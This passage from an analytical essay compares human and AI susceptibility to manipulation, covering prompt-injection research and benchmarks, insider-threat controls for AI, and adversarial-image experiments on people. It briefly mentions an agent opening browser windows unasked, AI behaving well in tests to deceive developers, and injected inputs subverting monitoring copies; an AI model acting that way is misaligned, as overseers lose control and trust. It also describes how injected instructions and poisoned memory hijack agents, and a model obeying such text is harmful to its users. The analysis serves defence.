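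Some of these results have no obvious parallel in fraud. When the researchers rephrased the fake reasoning to keep its meaning but remove its distinctive style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. A con artist's story usually has to be believable, but absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as well on the model as plausible ones (60% against 63%). The model seems to have treated the conclusion as one it had already reached, so the quality of the argument hardly mattered. People rarely face this problem, because other people's words reach them through their eyes and ears, so they can tell those words from their own thoughts.

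But Ye and colleagues also compare the model's mistake to judging strangers' professions by how they talk and dress instead of checking their ID. People often make that mistake, and the finance worker at Arup made a costly version of it by relying on faces and voices. The Decoder is right that the causes differ, but prompt injection and fraud can both use impersonation.

The Decoder's contrast between training people and repairing machines is also too sharp. OpenAI trains its agent against the same automated attacker, which generates injections, tests them in simulation and refines them. After one such update, the agent detected the resignation email and asked the user what to do. Training may not remove the underlying flaw, however. Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models now mostly resist fake reasoning, but apparently because they have learned to discount reasoning that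 sounds unlike their own. The models haven't become better at tracking where text came from. Even if the comparison with people were perfect, OpenAI couldn't use it to excuse its agent's failures, just as a bank can't excuse a fraud by pointing out that its clerks are only human.

### Predictions for images, text, persuasion and role-play

If people have the same kind of weakness, perturbations calculated on a good model of human vision should change what people see, even when they have time to look. The effect should grow as the models improve. Perturbations from ordinary classifiers might still do little, because those classifiers are poor models of human vision.

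Odd strings are harder for this view to explain. Its defenders can say that different strings would work on people and that only a search on a detailed model of the brain could find them, but this reply could make the argument unfalsifiable. Rewordings are a fairer test because researchers can try them on people without special access. On this view, rewordings that preserve meaning should change human decisions too, and by a similar amount if the weakness is similar in degree.

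If people and models share a weakness to persuasion, the same pressures should raise compliance in both. Researchers at the Wharton School have tested this prediction with classic persuasion techniques. The details should match too, so a good reason should work better than a silly one. The success of absurd justifications therefore counts against the view, at least for attacks that imitate a model's reasoning.

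Role-play should work on people who believe the false setting, as an office worker might believe a caller who claims to be from technical support. If models also give up their rules for an openly fictional scene, which actors normally don't, those who argue that people have the same kind of weakness need to find people who do the same.

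## Two views in between: shared tricks with missing defences, and alien but reliable enough

Some writers think that the same tricks work on people and models, but work more often on models because they lack the protection people usually have. An office worker who gets a fake call from technical support, for example, may have a procedure for resetting passwords, a colleague at the next desk or a feeling that something is odd. Other writers accept that models may be alien inside but don't think this makes them too unreliable to use.

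### What protects the cash drawer

In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, security specialists Schneier and Raghavan (2026) imagine a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger and fries, then tells the worker to ignore earlier instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. No worker would do it, but they say language models comply with equivalent requests.

Schneier and Raghavan attribute the worker's refusal to several layers of defence. Instinct and culture give people a rough sense of what is normal and make them especially careful when the stakes are high or an action can't be undone. People also remember who has helped or cheated them and respond in kind. Workplaces add procedures, approvals and a manager to ask. A worker can therefore weigh what a customer says against who is asking and what the job allows. People also have what they call an interruption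 reflex, which makes them stop and think again when something feels off.

All of these defences can fail, as they did when a telephone hoaxer posing as a police officer got restaurant managers to strip-search employees. But the hoaxer needed a long call, and the most successful con artists often take their time, whereas a model may give in to a single sentence. That is why Schneier and Raghavan call models "far more gullible than people" even though the tricks are familiar. They argue that models fall for flattery, false urgency and appeals to what everyone else thinks, in forms too crude to work on people.

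Schneier and Raghavan trace this to several faults. A model processes every level of context as one run of text. It can answer that a fast-food worker shouldn't give a customer the money, but it may have no way to tell whether it is serving at a restaurant or answering a hypothetical question. Developers have also trained models to please users and to answer rather than admit ignorance, so a model just decides where a worker would ask the boss. They regard the overconfidence and the eagerness to please as training choices, and the missing reflex as an engineering deficiency, but they think resistance to prompt injection requires fundamental advances in science.

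Some of their evidence is weaker than their explanation. They say these tricks wouldn't fool a third-grader, but phishing emails use false urgency and fool plenty of adults. They also mention a Taco Bell ordering system that crashed when a customer asked for 18,000 cups of water. A worker would have laughed, but the crash was a software fault that a limit on order size would prevent, and nobody had persuaded the system of anything. The essay gives no figures for how often people and models fall for comparable tricks.

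### Which defences AI systems had by late 2026

The crude form of the cash-drawer trick now rarely works on leading models. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes training models to prioritise the most trusted source when instructions come from safety policies, developers, users and online text. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for resisting direct attempts to override this ranking and 97.13% for resisting indirect ones, which arrive in outside material. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. The essay's main example, a drive-through customer speaking directly to the worker, is therefore the kind of attack that models now resist best. Models may still lack a real grasp of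 who is speaking, since Ye and colleagues found that they judge this largely by style.

Resistance to hidden instructions has improved too. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single strong attack on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time, and an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a Gray Swan benchmark in which an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against the newer Opus 5. The two tests may not be equally hard.

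Schneier's own assessment has shifted accordingly. In *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025), Schneier wrote that "zero agentic AI systems" were secure against such attacks. By July 2026 Schneier still thought nobody could prevent prompt injection in general, but said developers were getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A commenter disputed even the general claim, arguing that the paper behind it was about jailbreaks, not prompt injection, and that a model might not have to receive all its input in a single undifferentiated stream.

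Schneier and Raghavan warn that unless an agent has narrow training and passes unusual requests to a person, every action becomes a coin flip. The benchmark figures suggest something different. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$P_k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. With $p = 0.031$ and $k = 15$, the formula gives about 38%, but the measured figure was 20%, probably because the model's weaknesses cluster. In most situations it resists every attempt, and in a few it fails easily. Attackers will look for those few situations, even though ordinary users may never encounter them.

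Models now seem to have the interruption reflex. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* says that at high effort settings the model thinks before almost every reply, even to a greeting. The security company Reco found that when Opus 4.8 spotted an injected instruction, it said so, explained what was suspicious and declined. Fable 5 got nearly the same safety score by returning an empty response 61% of the time, which is less informative.

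A pause doesn't guarantee a good decision, though. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, attackers had succeeded by the 200th attempt 78.6% of the time without additional safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. Claude also paused in the Mexican case before going ahead.

AI agents can now also check with a person before acting, but that person may not be paying attention. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests and that approving so many leads them to stop reading closely. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't show that users approve attacks, but asking only helps if the user considers the request. Anthropic responded by using classifiers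 to reduce the number of requests that reach the user.

Models are also inconsistent about when they ask for permission. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, the programmer Willison (2026) describes asking Fable 5 to look into a stray scrollbar and returning to find it opening browser windows without being told to. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.2 has a section on the opposite problem, agents that ask for approval they don't need.

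Learning from experience is probably the largest remaining gap. Some agents keep a memory between sessions, but Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, includes poisoned memory among four kinds of attack that research teams carried out within ten days. A record of past dealings protects an agent only if outsiders can't write to it. Developers can also retrain a model on attacks that have worked before, which is the nearest equivalent to remembering who cheated you. But Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain many copies of the same attack. Seeing the same scam repeatedly doesn't teach a person much about the next one either, but it would hardly make them easier to fool.

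Limits on what an agent can do don't depend on its judgement. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as the first of seven steps in an attack. Later steps include gaining extra privileges, establishing a lasting presence and spreading to other systems, and defenders can intervene at any of them. OpenAI's checks on outgoing data follow the same principle. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but demanding, because somebody has to configure each new capability.

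Many products don't have these defences or don't use them well. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) covers a review in which only 11% of 100 commercially used agents withstood a single hostile document. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from a company that sells security services, reports successful attacks on every provider's leading models in realistic office tasks. Schneier and Raghavan's description therefore still fits much of what companies have deployed, but it is now too harsh for the best models in well-protected settings.

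They conclude that an agent can be any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three. A drive-through needs a fast and secure system, so they would train it only on food orders and have it refer everything else to a manager. But among the GPT-5.6 models on the Gray Swan benchmark, the most capable was also the hardest to hijack. Attackers succeeded against it 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 30.4% and 43.9% for the others, so capability and security can evidently improve together. Security does seem to make agents slower, since reasoning before each reply and waiting for approval both take time.

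A reader of Schneier on Security predicted that as models become more like people, ordinary social engineering will again be the main problem. If that is right, giving models the missing defences would make their remaining failures look more human.

### Alien concepts that work well enough

Schneier and Raghavan hope to make models more secure by giving them something like human judgement. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how much safety depends on a model being human-like. His November 2025 essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, replies to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that training produces a tangle of strange drives. Carlsmith was about to join Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity.

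Carlsmith calls motivations "human-like" if they are built from human concepts, whatever they aim at. An AI that wanted to fill the world with paperclips would count, as long as its concept of a paperclip matched ours. Carlsmith finds it quite plausible that current AIs have stranger motivations than that, though pretraining on human writing may have given them human concepts of honesty and helpfulness early on. Early humans, by contrast, had no concept of reproductive fitness, so natural selection could not build their motivations from one.

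Image classifiers are Carlsmith's main example. They misclassify adversarial examples that people would classify correctly, which suggests that they don't recognise cats as people do. Yet they label most new photographs of cats correctly, including many unlike those in their training. Following instructions can be seen as a similar task, in which the system identifies the available actions that fit a common-sense reading of the instructions and picks one. If an alien concept of "cat" is good enough for labelling photographs, an alien concept of "what I was asked to do" might be good enough for following instructions.

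Carlsmith makes the same point with an invented virtue called "schmonesty". One AI cares about honesty and another about schmonesty, which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. The second AI is dangerous only if the two concepts differ in a situation that it actually encounters and that matters. Similarly, two honest people may disagree about what honesty requires in a far-fetched example and still be equally trustworthy in daily life.

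How much error is tolerable in an AI's values or concepts depends on the AI's job. Yudkowsky calls an AI "sovereign" if people could safely let it shape the whole future without correction. Carlsmith accepts that such an AI would need exactly the right values, because a powerful system searching for the best possible world by a slightly wrong standard would find the cases where the standard fails. He instead wants developers to build systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. Such a system uses its concepts to reject unacceptable actions, so it isn't searching for extreme cases that would expose errors in those concepts. Similarly, labelling an unfamiliar cat correctly takes a less exact concept of a cat than designing the most cat-like image possible.

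Carlsmith has serious reservations. Alien concepts make it harder to predict how a system will behave in new situations, and an AI that could destroy the world would have to meet a far higher standard than an image classifier. An AI pursuing a long-term goal might find a harmful way to achieve it that its rules don't exclude. It might also behave well in tests to deceive its developers, which an image classifier would not do. Carlsmith says that relying on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives would be extremely dangerous, and hopes that less powerful ones can help researchers find an alternative.

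The evidence of good behaviour so far is also disputed. Carlsmith complains that pessimists learn from every strange incident but not from the many cases in which AIs behave well in new circumstances. One reader replied that an AI interested only in reward would also behave well as long as it couldn't escape control. That reply somewhat weakens claims about motives, but not the narrower claim that a system can be dependable in the conditions where people have tested it.

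### When an attacker chooses the inputs

Carlsmith writes about "non-adversarial" generalisation, but the adversary that the phrase excludes is an AI that deceives its testers. An outside attacker is a separate problem, and a harder one for the argument than the comparison with cats suggests. Let $D$ describe how often each input turns up in ordinary use, $B$ be the set of inputs on which the system behaves badly, and $A$ be the set of inputs an attacker can supply. Being reliable in ordinary use and being safe from attack are then different conditions:

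$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[\,x \in B\,] \le \eta \qquad \text{and} \qquad A \cap B = \varnothing$$

The first is that bad behaviour is rare in ordinary use, with probability at most some small $\eta$. The second is that no input available to the attacker causes bad behaviour. A system can meet the first and fail the second, as the network trained on two spheres did.

Carlsmith's standard is safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs an AI actually receives. These include attackers' inputs, so the standard is no longer lenient once somebody is choosing inputs for their bad effects. The contrast between labelling a cat and designing the most cat-like image also no longer holds when there is an attacker. Carlsmith points out that researchers could find a network's idea of the perfect cat by searching for the image it most confidently labels "cat". An attacker with white-box access uses the same kind of search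 to build an adversarial example, and so can push the AI's concepts to extremes even if the AI never does so itself.

An AI that follows instructions is also vulnerable to prompt injection, which works by confusing it about whose instructions to follow. A sovereign AI, one that accepted no human input, would be immune to this attack, though frightening for other reasons.

A weaker form of the argument still holds. Perfect safety is too strict a standard, because few attackers can try every possible input, and a defender can limit both the number of attempts and the damage from a success. Carlsmith already treats safety as relative to a particular setting and recommends restricting what an AI can do. With Opus 4.6, for example, the attack that often succeeded when the model operated a graphical interface failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

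Test results can support this kind of limited claim. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents in Anthropic's own software failed in all 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks to come, the true rate of vulnerable scenarios could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Attackers don't choose their attacks at random, so the figure is weak evidence about an attacker who invents something new.

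Carlsmith also expects that if a few copies of an AI go wrong on very odd inputs, developers can use the rest to deal with them. This is reasonable for accidents, which are unlikely to affect every copy at once, but less so for attacks, because an input that subverts one copy may subvert them all, including those assigned to monitor the others.

### Treating AI systems as possible insiders

Organisations already rely on people whose motives they can't inspect. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) suggest adapting for AI the methods that protect employers from their own staff. Paul Martin is a former head of the UK government's protective security agency, and Sarah Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and say the definition works equally well with "entity" in place of "person".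 The definition covers both an employee who sells secrets and one who is manipulated by outsiders, so it also fits an AI agent that obeys an injected instruction.

Some of the methods apply before an employer grants trust. For an AI system, the developer's description of the model and its test results could serve as a CV, and a public body could keep something like a criminal record of past incidents. After granting trust, employers monitor staff for unusual behaviour and watch for "privilege creep", the gradual build-up of access that nobody remembers to cancel. Martin and Mercer would do the same with AI systems and would have models from different vendors check each other's work, as colleagues do. Using different vendors should reduce correlated failure, though less so if attacks transfer between their models.

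Ongoing checks matter more than initial ones. Most known human insiders became harmful only after they joined, and an AI system can also change after deployment when it meets new data or an attacker's prompt. With prompt injection, the change can happen within one session, so there may be no growing grievance for a manager to notice. But AI systems are easier to test than people, because an employer can run far more automated tests on a model than a person would tolerate.

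Martin and Mercer acknowledge that while competence and consistency carry over from people to machines fairly well, good intentions do not, because behaviour that looks like calculated deceit may come from a model's statistical handling of an ambiguous prompt. Checks on job applicants, such as those on identity documents and debts, have only loose analogies for AI systems. People can be punished for what they do, but it is unclear whether an AI system could be accountable in any meaningful sense, so deterrence has to target outsiders who might try to manipulate the system.

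They also note that human wellbeing and survival depend on relationships with others, whereas AI systems work in teams only because people assign them to. AI systems therefore lack one of the defences on Schneier and Raghavan's list, the wish to keep the trust of people they will meet again. Models can respond to flattery and politeness much as people do, but Martin and Mercer warn that the underlying mechanisms are very different and poorly understood. A century of psychology helps explain human behaviour in general, but personnel security rests on limited evidence, so some of the methods they propose to borrow have not been shown to work well even on people.

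## Whether images that fool machines also fool people

Images allow the most direct comparison between people and machines, because an experimenter can show both the same picture and ask what it is. In experiments since 2018, perturbations calculated on ordinary networks have had little effect on people, which largely fits the alien-concepts view. The results for robust networks largely fit the argument from access, because perturbations calculated on them can change what people report seeing.

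### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether perturbations designed to fool neural networks also work on people. A perturbation that fools several networks at once is more likely to transfer, meaning that it also fools a network it was not built on, so they calculated each perturbation against ten networks together. They placed a model of the retina in front of every network so that the perturbation couldn't depend on fine detail that people can't see.

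Thirty-eight people took part. Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), and then ten high-contrast random patterns, called masks, replaced it for 20 milliseconds each. Each session used one pair of categories (cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage), and the viewer pressed one of two buttons to say which the picture showed. At this speed people make mistakes even on ordinary pictures, so a small extra effect becomes measurable. The brain also has little time to use its feedback connections, which the networks lacked.

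In one of the four conditions, the pictures had no perturbation. In another, a perturbation pushed the networks towards the wrong member of the pair, so that they labelled a cat "dog". The perturbation changed brightness by up to 32 steps on a scale of 255, which people could notice but which generally didn't change what they saw if they had time to look.

In the third condition, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it. The flipped version had the same strength and texture but no longer lined up with the cat's outline. It changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, whereas the unflipped attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. Any noise makes a picture harder to recognise, but if people also made more mistakes with the unflipped version than with the flipped one, a general loss of picture quality could not be the reason.

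In the fourth condition, both answer choices were wrong. For example, the picture might show an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", and the viewer had to choose between "cat" and "dog". Blurring could make the aeroplane harder to recognise, but it would not give viewers a reason to prefer "dog".

More than half the time, people chose the category that the perturbation favoured, and this held for all three pairs. When a correct answer was available, most people did worse with the adversarial perturbation than with the flipped one: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 23 of 32 for the vegetables, and 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, though the overall difference for spiders and snakes was borderline. The effect was small. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers note in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that human accuracy fell by less than 10% compared with normal pictures, while networks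 misclassified the perturbed pictures with high confidence.

Viewers without a time limit were generally not fooled. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. People may use feedback in the brain to correct a mistaken first impression, which would make them more robust than the networks. Or people may be just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that can't be found by attacking networks that lack feedback. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

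Whether an image has fooled a person depends on what counts as a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues stress that an adversarial example is an input designed to cause a mistake, not one on which machines and people disagree. Under the second definition, nobody could make an adversarial example for a person. Some questions, such as whether a number is prime, have answers that don't depend on human opinion, but for pictures the researchers had to rely on the label people had given the original. By that standard, someone can misidentify a picture at a glance that they would identify correctly with more time. The standard becomes doubtful if a perturbation also changes what people see when they take their time, as happened in later experiments.

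### Smaller changes and unlimited time

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), several of the same researchers then tried much smaller perturbations, of 2 to 16 steps, and let people look for as long as they liked. People rarely misname a picture changed this little, so the researchers used a more sensitive test, showing two versions of the same photograph side by side and asking which looked more like, say, a cat. Each of the three main experiments had about 390 participants.

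In the first of these, the photograph showed a cat, and the perturbations made networks either more or less confident of that. People tended to choose the version that networks found more cat-like, but that version might simply have been sharper. In the second, the photograph showed something else, and people chose between a version with a perturbation towards "cat" and one with the mirror image of that perturbation. They might have been choosing the more distorted picture, although a control experiment suggested that they weren't.

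The third experiment is the most convincing. It used two versions of the same image, such as an omelette, with one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The researchers sometimes asked which version looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like a truck. People's choices changed with the question, which differences in sharpness or distortion alone can't explain. The weakness of this design is that the question is rather silly, and people may have interpreted it in different ways.

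In all three experiments, people made the choice the networks predicted more often than the 50% expected from guessing, by roughly 3 to 7 percentage points. Even a perturbation of two steps had a reliable effect. In the third experiment, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time with these smallest perturbations, while a network not used to calculate the perturbations made it 85.3% of the time.

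The gap is wider than those percentages suggest, because guessing already gives 50%. Suppose that a viewer follows the perturbation on a fraction $q$ of trials and guesses on the others. The share of predicted choices is then

$$P = q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - q)$$

People followed the perturbation on 4% of trials ($P = 0.52$), while the network followed it on about 71% ($P = 0.853$). People are therefore sensitive to the perturbations that fool machines, but only slightly.

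Larger perturbations can still cause some mistakes without a time limit. When people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs in pictures with 32-step perturbations, they got 13.5% wrong, compared with 8.9% when the perturbation was flipped. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that some of this difference may arise because the perturbation covers an important part of the animal that the flipped version might miss. The same doubt applies to the flipped control in the 2018 experiment, but not to the trials in which people chose between two wrong answers.

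Veerabadran and colleagues also looked for the cause of the shared sensitivity by comparing two kinds of network. Convolutional networks scan a picture with small local filters, a design inspired by the visual cortex. Self-attention networks, originally developed for language, compare distant parts of the picture directly. Perturbations from both kinds influenced people, but when people had to choose between them, they more often found the self-attention version closer to the target category. The self-attention perturbations also tended to follow the edges of objects more closely. The researchers conclude that people and networks, whatever their internal structure, have become sensitive to the same subtle statistical patterns in natural images. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

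### Guessing the machine's label

Another kind of adversarial image looks like an abstract pattern or television static, but a classifier confidently labels it as a familiar object. People might still see why the classifier labeled an image "bagel", even though nobody would mistake it for a real one. When Zhou and Firestone asked people to choose between the classifier's label and a random alternative, people chose the classifier's label 74% of the time. Zhou and Firestone also reported that when people had 48 labels to choose from, 88% of them agreed with the classifier more often than chance would predict.

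The 88% is the share of people who matched the machine on at least two of 48 pictures. Someone guessing among the 48 labels would match it about once. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that blindfolded participants would have scored about 45% on this measure. The average participant matched the machine on about 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% by chance, and none of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels matched it on as many as half.

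Their own experiments suggest that much of the remaining agreement came from educated guesses. One pattern, which a network labelled "volcano", contained a bright orange curve. "Volcano" is easy to pick over random alternatives, but much harder to pick over "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can also have a bright orange curve. With four random labels per picture, people agreed with the machine 49.8% of the time. With four labels chosen to share the picture's obvious features, agreement fell to 28.5%. Random guessing would give 25%. The network was more than 99% confident in its labels, even with a thousand to choose from.

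Agreement between people and machines fell to chance for static-like pictures that the researchers generated. They also tested pictures that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way, because images that transfer so well between machines might also transfer to people. When the alternatives shared the picture's features, people chose the machines' label less often than chance would predict.

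Zhou and Firestone argued that people may miss some adversarial patterns because of the limits of their eyesight, not because their concepts differ. Dujmović and colleagues replied that the same method produced some pictures that people could interpret and others that they couldn't, and that some attacks use changes anyone can see, such as a different colour or pose. Researchers also tested visible changes in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), laying geometric patterns over photographs and making them gradually more opaque. People's accuracy declined slowly while the models' fell sharply, and at the highest opacity even the best models got about 13% of the pictures wrong that people got right. Poor eyesight could hardly explain that difference, since the patterns were clearly visible and the models made the errors.

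Zhou and Firestone also argue, more convincingly, that people can say a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one, while a classifier has to choose a label and can't make that distinction. Some of its apparent strangeness so comes from the task its designers gave it. This helps explain why a network gives a meaningless pattern any label at all, but not why it scores "volcano" so much higher than "table lamp".

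### Perturbations from robust networks

All of these results concern images designed to fool ordinary networks. The perturbations with which Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo changed about 90% of people's answers came from robust networks instead. The researchers measured the size of a perturbation as

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i^2}$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to one of the $n = 150{,}528$ numbers in the picture, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The size of 30 that they used, spread evenly, would change each number by $30/\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.077$, or about 20 steps out of 255. For comparison, two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart on this measure.

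A perturbation of this size is larger than any that Veerabadran and colleagues used, but within the 32-step limit of the 2018 experiment, which produced only a small effect. The choice of network therefore matters more than the size of the perturbation, and Gaziv and colleagues confirmed this by comparing their network with an ordinary one. The network probably matters because training on adversarial examples makes it ignore faint, scattered changes. An attacker then has to add something closer to a recognisable feature, such as fur or a beak, to change its answer, and people respond to such features too.

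The researchers also altered pictures of one animal to push people towards seeing one of eight other categories. People chose the intended category about 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing among the nine options. Blending in a real photograph of the intended animal, within the same limit on how much the image could change, had no such effect, so the network's changes were much more efficient than mixing two pictures.

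Time pressure doesn't explain these results. The pictures appeared for 200 milliseconds with no masking image afterwards, and varying the time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. Gaziv and colleagues did not test unlimited viewing, but 800 milliseconds is usually plenty of time to recognise an animal.

These viewers made a mistake only if the original label still applied. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues examined this in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), using small photographs of ten kinds of object and perturbations of at most 8 steps. Their best robust network labelled about 74% of the attacked pictures correctly. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then tried to label the 2,629 pictures it had got wrong. From these answers, the researchers judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object.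 In 39% of those, the network and most of the human viewers gave the same wrong answer.

Assuming people would have labelled all the other pictures correctly, their average accuracy would have been about 90%. This is a rough estimate, because there were only three viewers, all from the research team. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far more data and larger models could improve robust networks, and that projection also levelled off near 90%. They conclude that some of the remaining errors come from the test, which marks an answer wrong even when the perturbation has changed what the picture shows. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports a similar effect at a lecture, where the audience saw a perturbed house as a road and a perturbed sea as a mountain. This is little more than an anecdote, because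 it involved only two pictures and a short list of possible answers.

These results weaken the view that a small perturbation must be meaningless to people. But if people misread a picture because its content has changed, it is more like a retouched photograph than like the adversarial examples that first made machine vision seem alien, in which people see no relevant change.

### What happens in the visual system

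Recordings from monkeys suggest that the brain registers even smaller changes. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, each recording site responded more strongly to some categories of picture than to others. On average, a perturbation slightly larger than 2.5 on the same measure of size was enough to make a site respond to a picture from its least preferred category as strongly as to one from its most preferred. That is less than two steps of brightness if spread evenly. At a size of 10, the response was stronger than any that pictures from the most preferred category normally produced, although Guo and colleagues note that the altered pictures usually didn't look like that category.

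Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that Guo et al.'s result reveals little about whether perception is fragile. They assume that the monkey still recognised the dogs. If it did, recognition must depend on the combined activity of many neurons, and a system can be robust even if its individual parts are not. This objection is strong because the experiment measured only neurons.

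In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) designed nearly invisible changes to images that strongly raised activity at one chosen recording site in a monkey's brain and left neighbouring sites largely unaffected. The effects were weaker than their model predicted, and this study also measured only neural activity, so it doesn't show whether the changes would alter choices.

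*Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020) does report human choices. More than half the time, its targeted changes led people to classify human faces as monkeys, monkey faces as human, and noise as human faces. But the changes worked better than simple blending only at making human faces pass for monkeys, and Veerabadran and colleagues point out that they were not subtle. The neural evidence therefore shows that small perturbations can affect the brain's object-recognition areas, but it doesn't yet show that perturbations that small change what people see.

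### Where robust networks and people still disagree

If robust networks can find perturbations that change human perception, they might be expected to categorise pictures much as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with 1,008 pictures designed to make two robust classifiers disagree. For each picture $x$, they chose two categories, $A$ and $B$, and minimised

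$$L(x) = -\log f_1(A \mid x) - \log f_2(B \mid x)$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the probabilities given by the two classifiers. The value is lowest when the first is confident that the picture shows, say, a lion and the second is confident that it shows a race car. An image generator trained on photographs produced the pictures, so they contained object-like forms and not just static.

Sixty people then chose between the two categories, with ten people judging each picture. On pictures designed to make them disagree with another classifier, the four classifiers predicted individual people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority answer among the other people who saw the same picture predicted those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers did no better on pictures where all ten people agreed, or when people said they were certain.

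The design guarantees part of this result. The two classifiers in a pair always gave opposite answers, so each human choice had to match exactly one of them, and the average agreement across the four had to be 50%. But one classifier could still have agreed with people much more often than the others. Reznik and colleagues simulated a classifier whose judgements matched people's and found that it would have agreed with them about 86% to 88% of the time, far more often than any of the four did.

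Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, give a fairer measure. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. These classifiers matched human judgement more closely than the main result suggests. Those with better robustness scores were not noticeably closer to human judgement.

The 17 classifiers agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people. On these pictures, each network seems to have its own peculiarities, whereas critics who speak of alien concepts sometimes imply that machines all share one strange way of seeing. But the pictures were chosen to make classifiers disagree, so they probably exaggerate how much networks disagree in general.

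These findings are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues. Training on adversarial examples constrains a network's answers only within a short distance of ordinary photographs. The generated pictures could lie much further away, where that training doesn't directly constrain the answers. People and robust networks can therefore respond to some of the same small changes and still draw the boundary between a lion and a race car in different places.

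The researchers also designed the pictures to exploit particular classifiers but not particular people. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that each person may have weaknesses that nobody has looked for. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came closer to looking for them in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*. They trained separate networks on individual participants' answers, then generated ambiguous handwritten digits meant to make one person see, for example, a 3 and another a 5. When two people did split between the intended digits, they split in the predicted direction about 12 percentage points more often than with the original, untailored pictures. This suggests that an attacker could exploit differences between individuals, although neither person was wrong, because an ambiguous digit has no correct answer.

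### In what sense images have a human counterpart

The same image can mislead both a person and a machine, which is the strictest sense of "counterpart", but only under certain conditions. Perturbations made using ordinary networks can mislead people who see a picture for less than a tenth of a second. When people have more time, these perturbations mostly just bias their choice between two nearly identical pictures. Perturbations made using robust networks change what people report even after a longer look, though this counts as misleading them only if the original label is still treated as the right answer. Many static-like images that fool machines do not mislead people at all.

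In the looser sense, an attack on a machine has a human counterpart if people can be fooled through the same kind of mechanism. This applies to perturbations that alter edges, textures and other visible signs of an object, but not to patterns that networks label confidently and people can't interpret even when told the answer.

A shared cause is plausible for the first group, since people and networks both learn from the regularities of natural images. But Reznik and colleagues found disagreements that show people and robust networks have not learned the same categories. Nobody yet knows how much of people's resistance comes from feedback in the brain.

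Whether people are fooled about as often as a network depends on the network. Ordinary networks are fooled far more easily than people. Nobody can calculate an attack directly on a person, so Gaziv and colleagues made the comparison with robust networks as even as they could by testing the perturbations on a separately trained network of the same type. The perturbations had to be about twice as large to mislead people as often as that network. This gap is surprisingly small, and a better model of human vision might narrow it further.

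## Whether odd strings and trivial rewordings have a human equivalent

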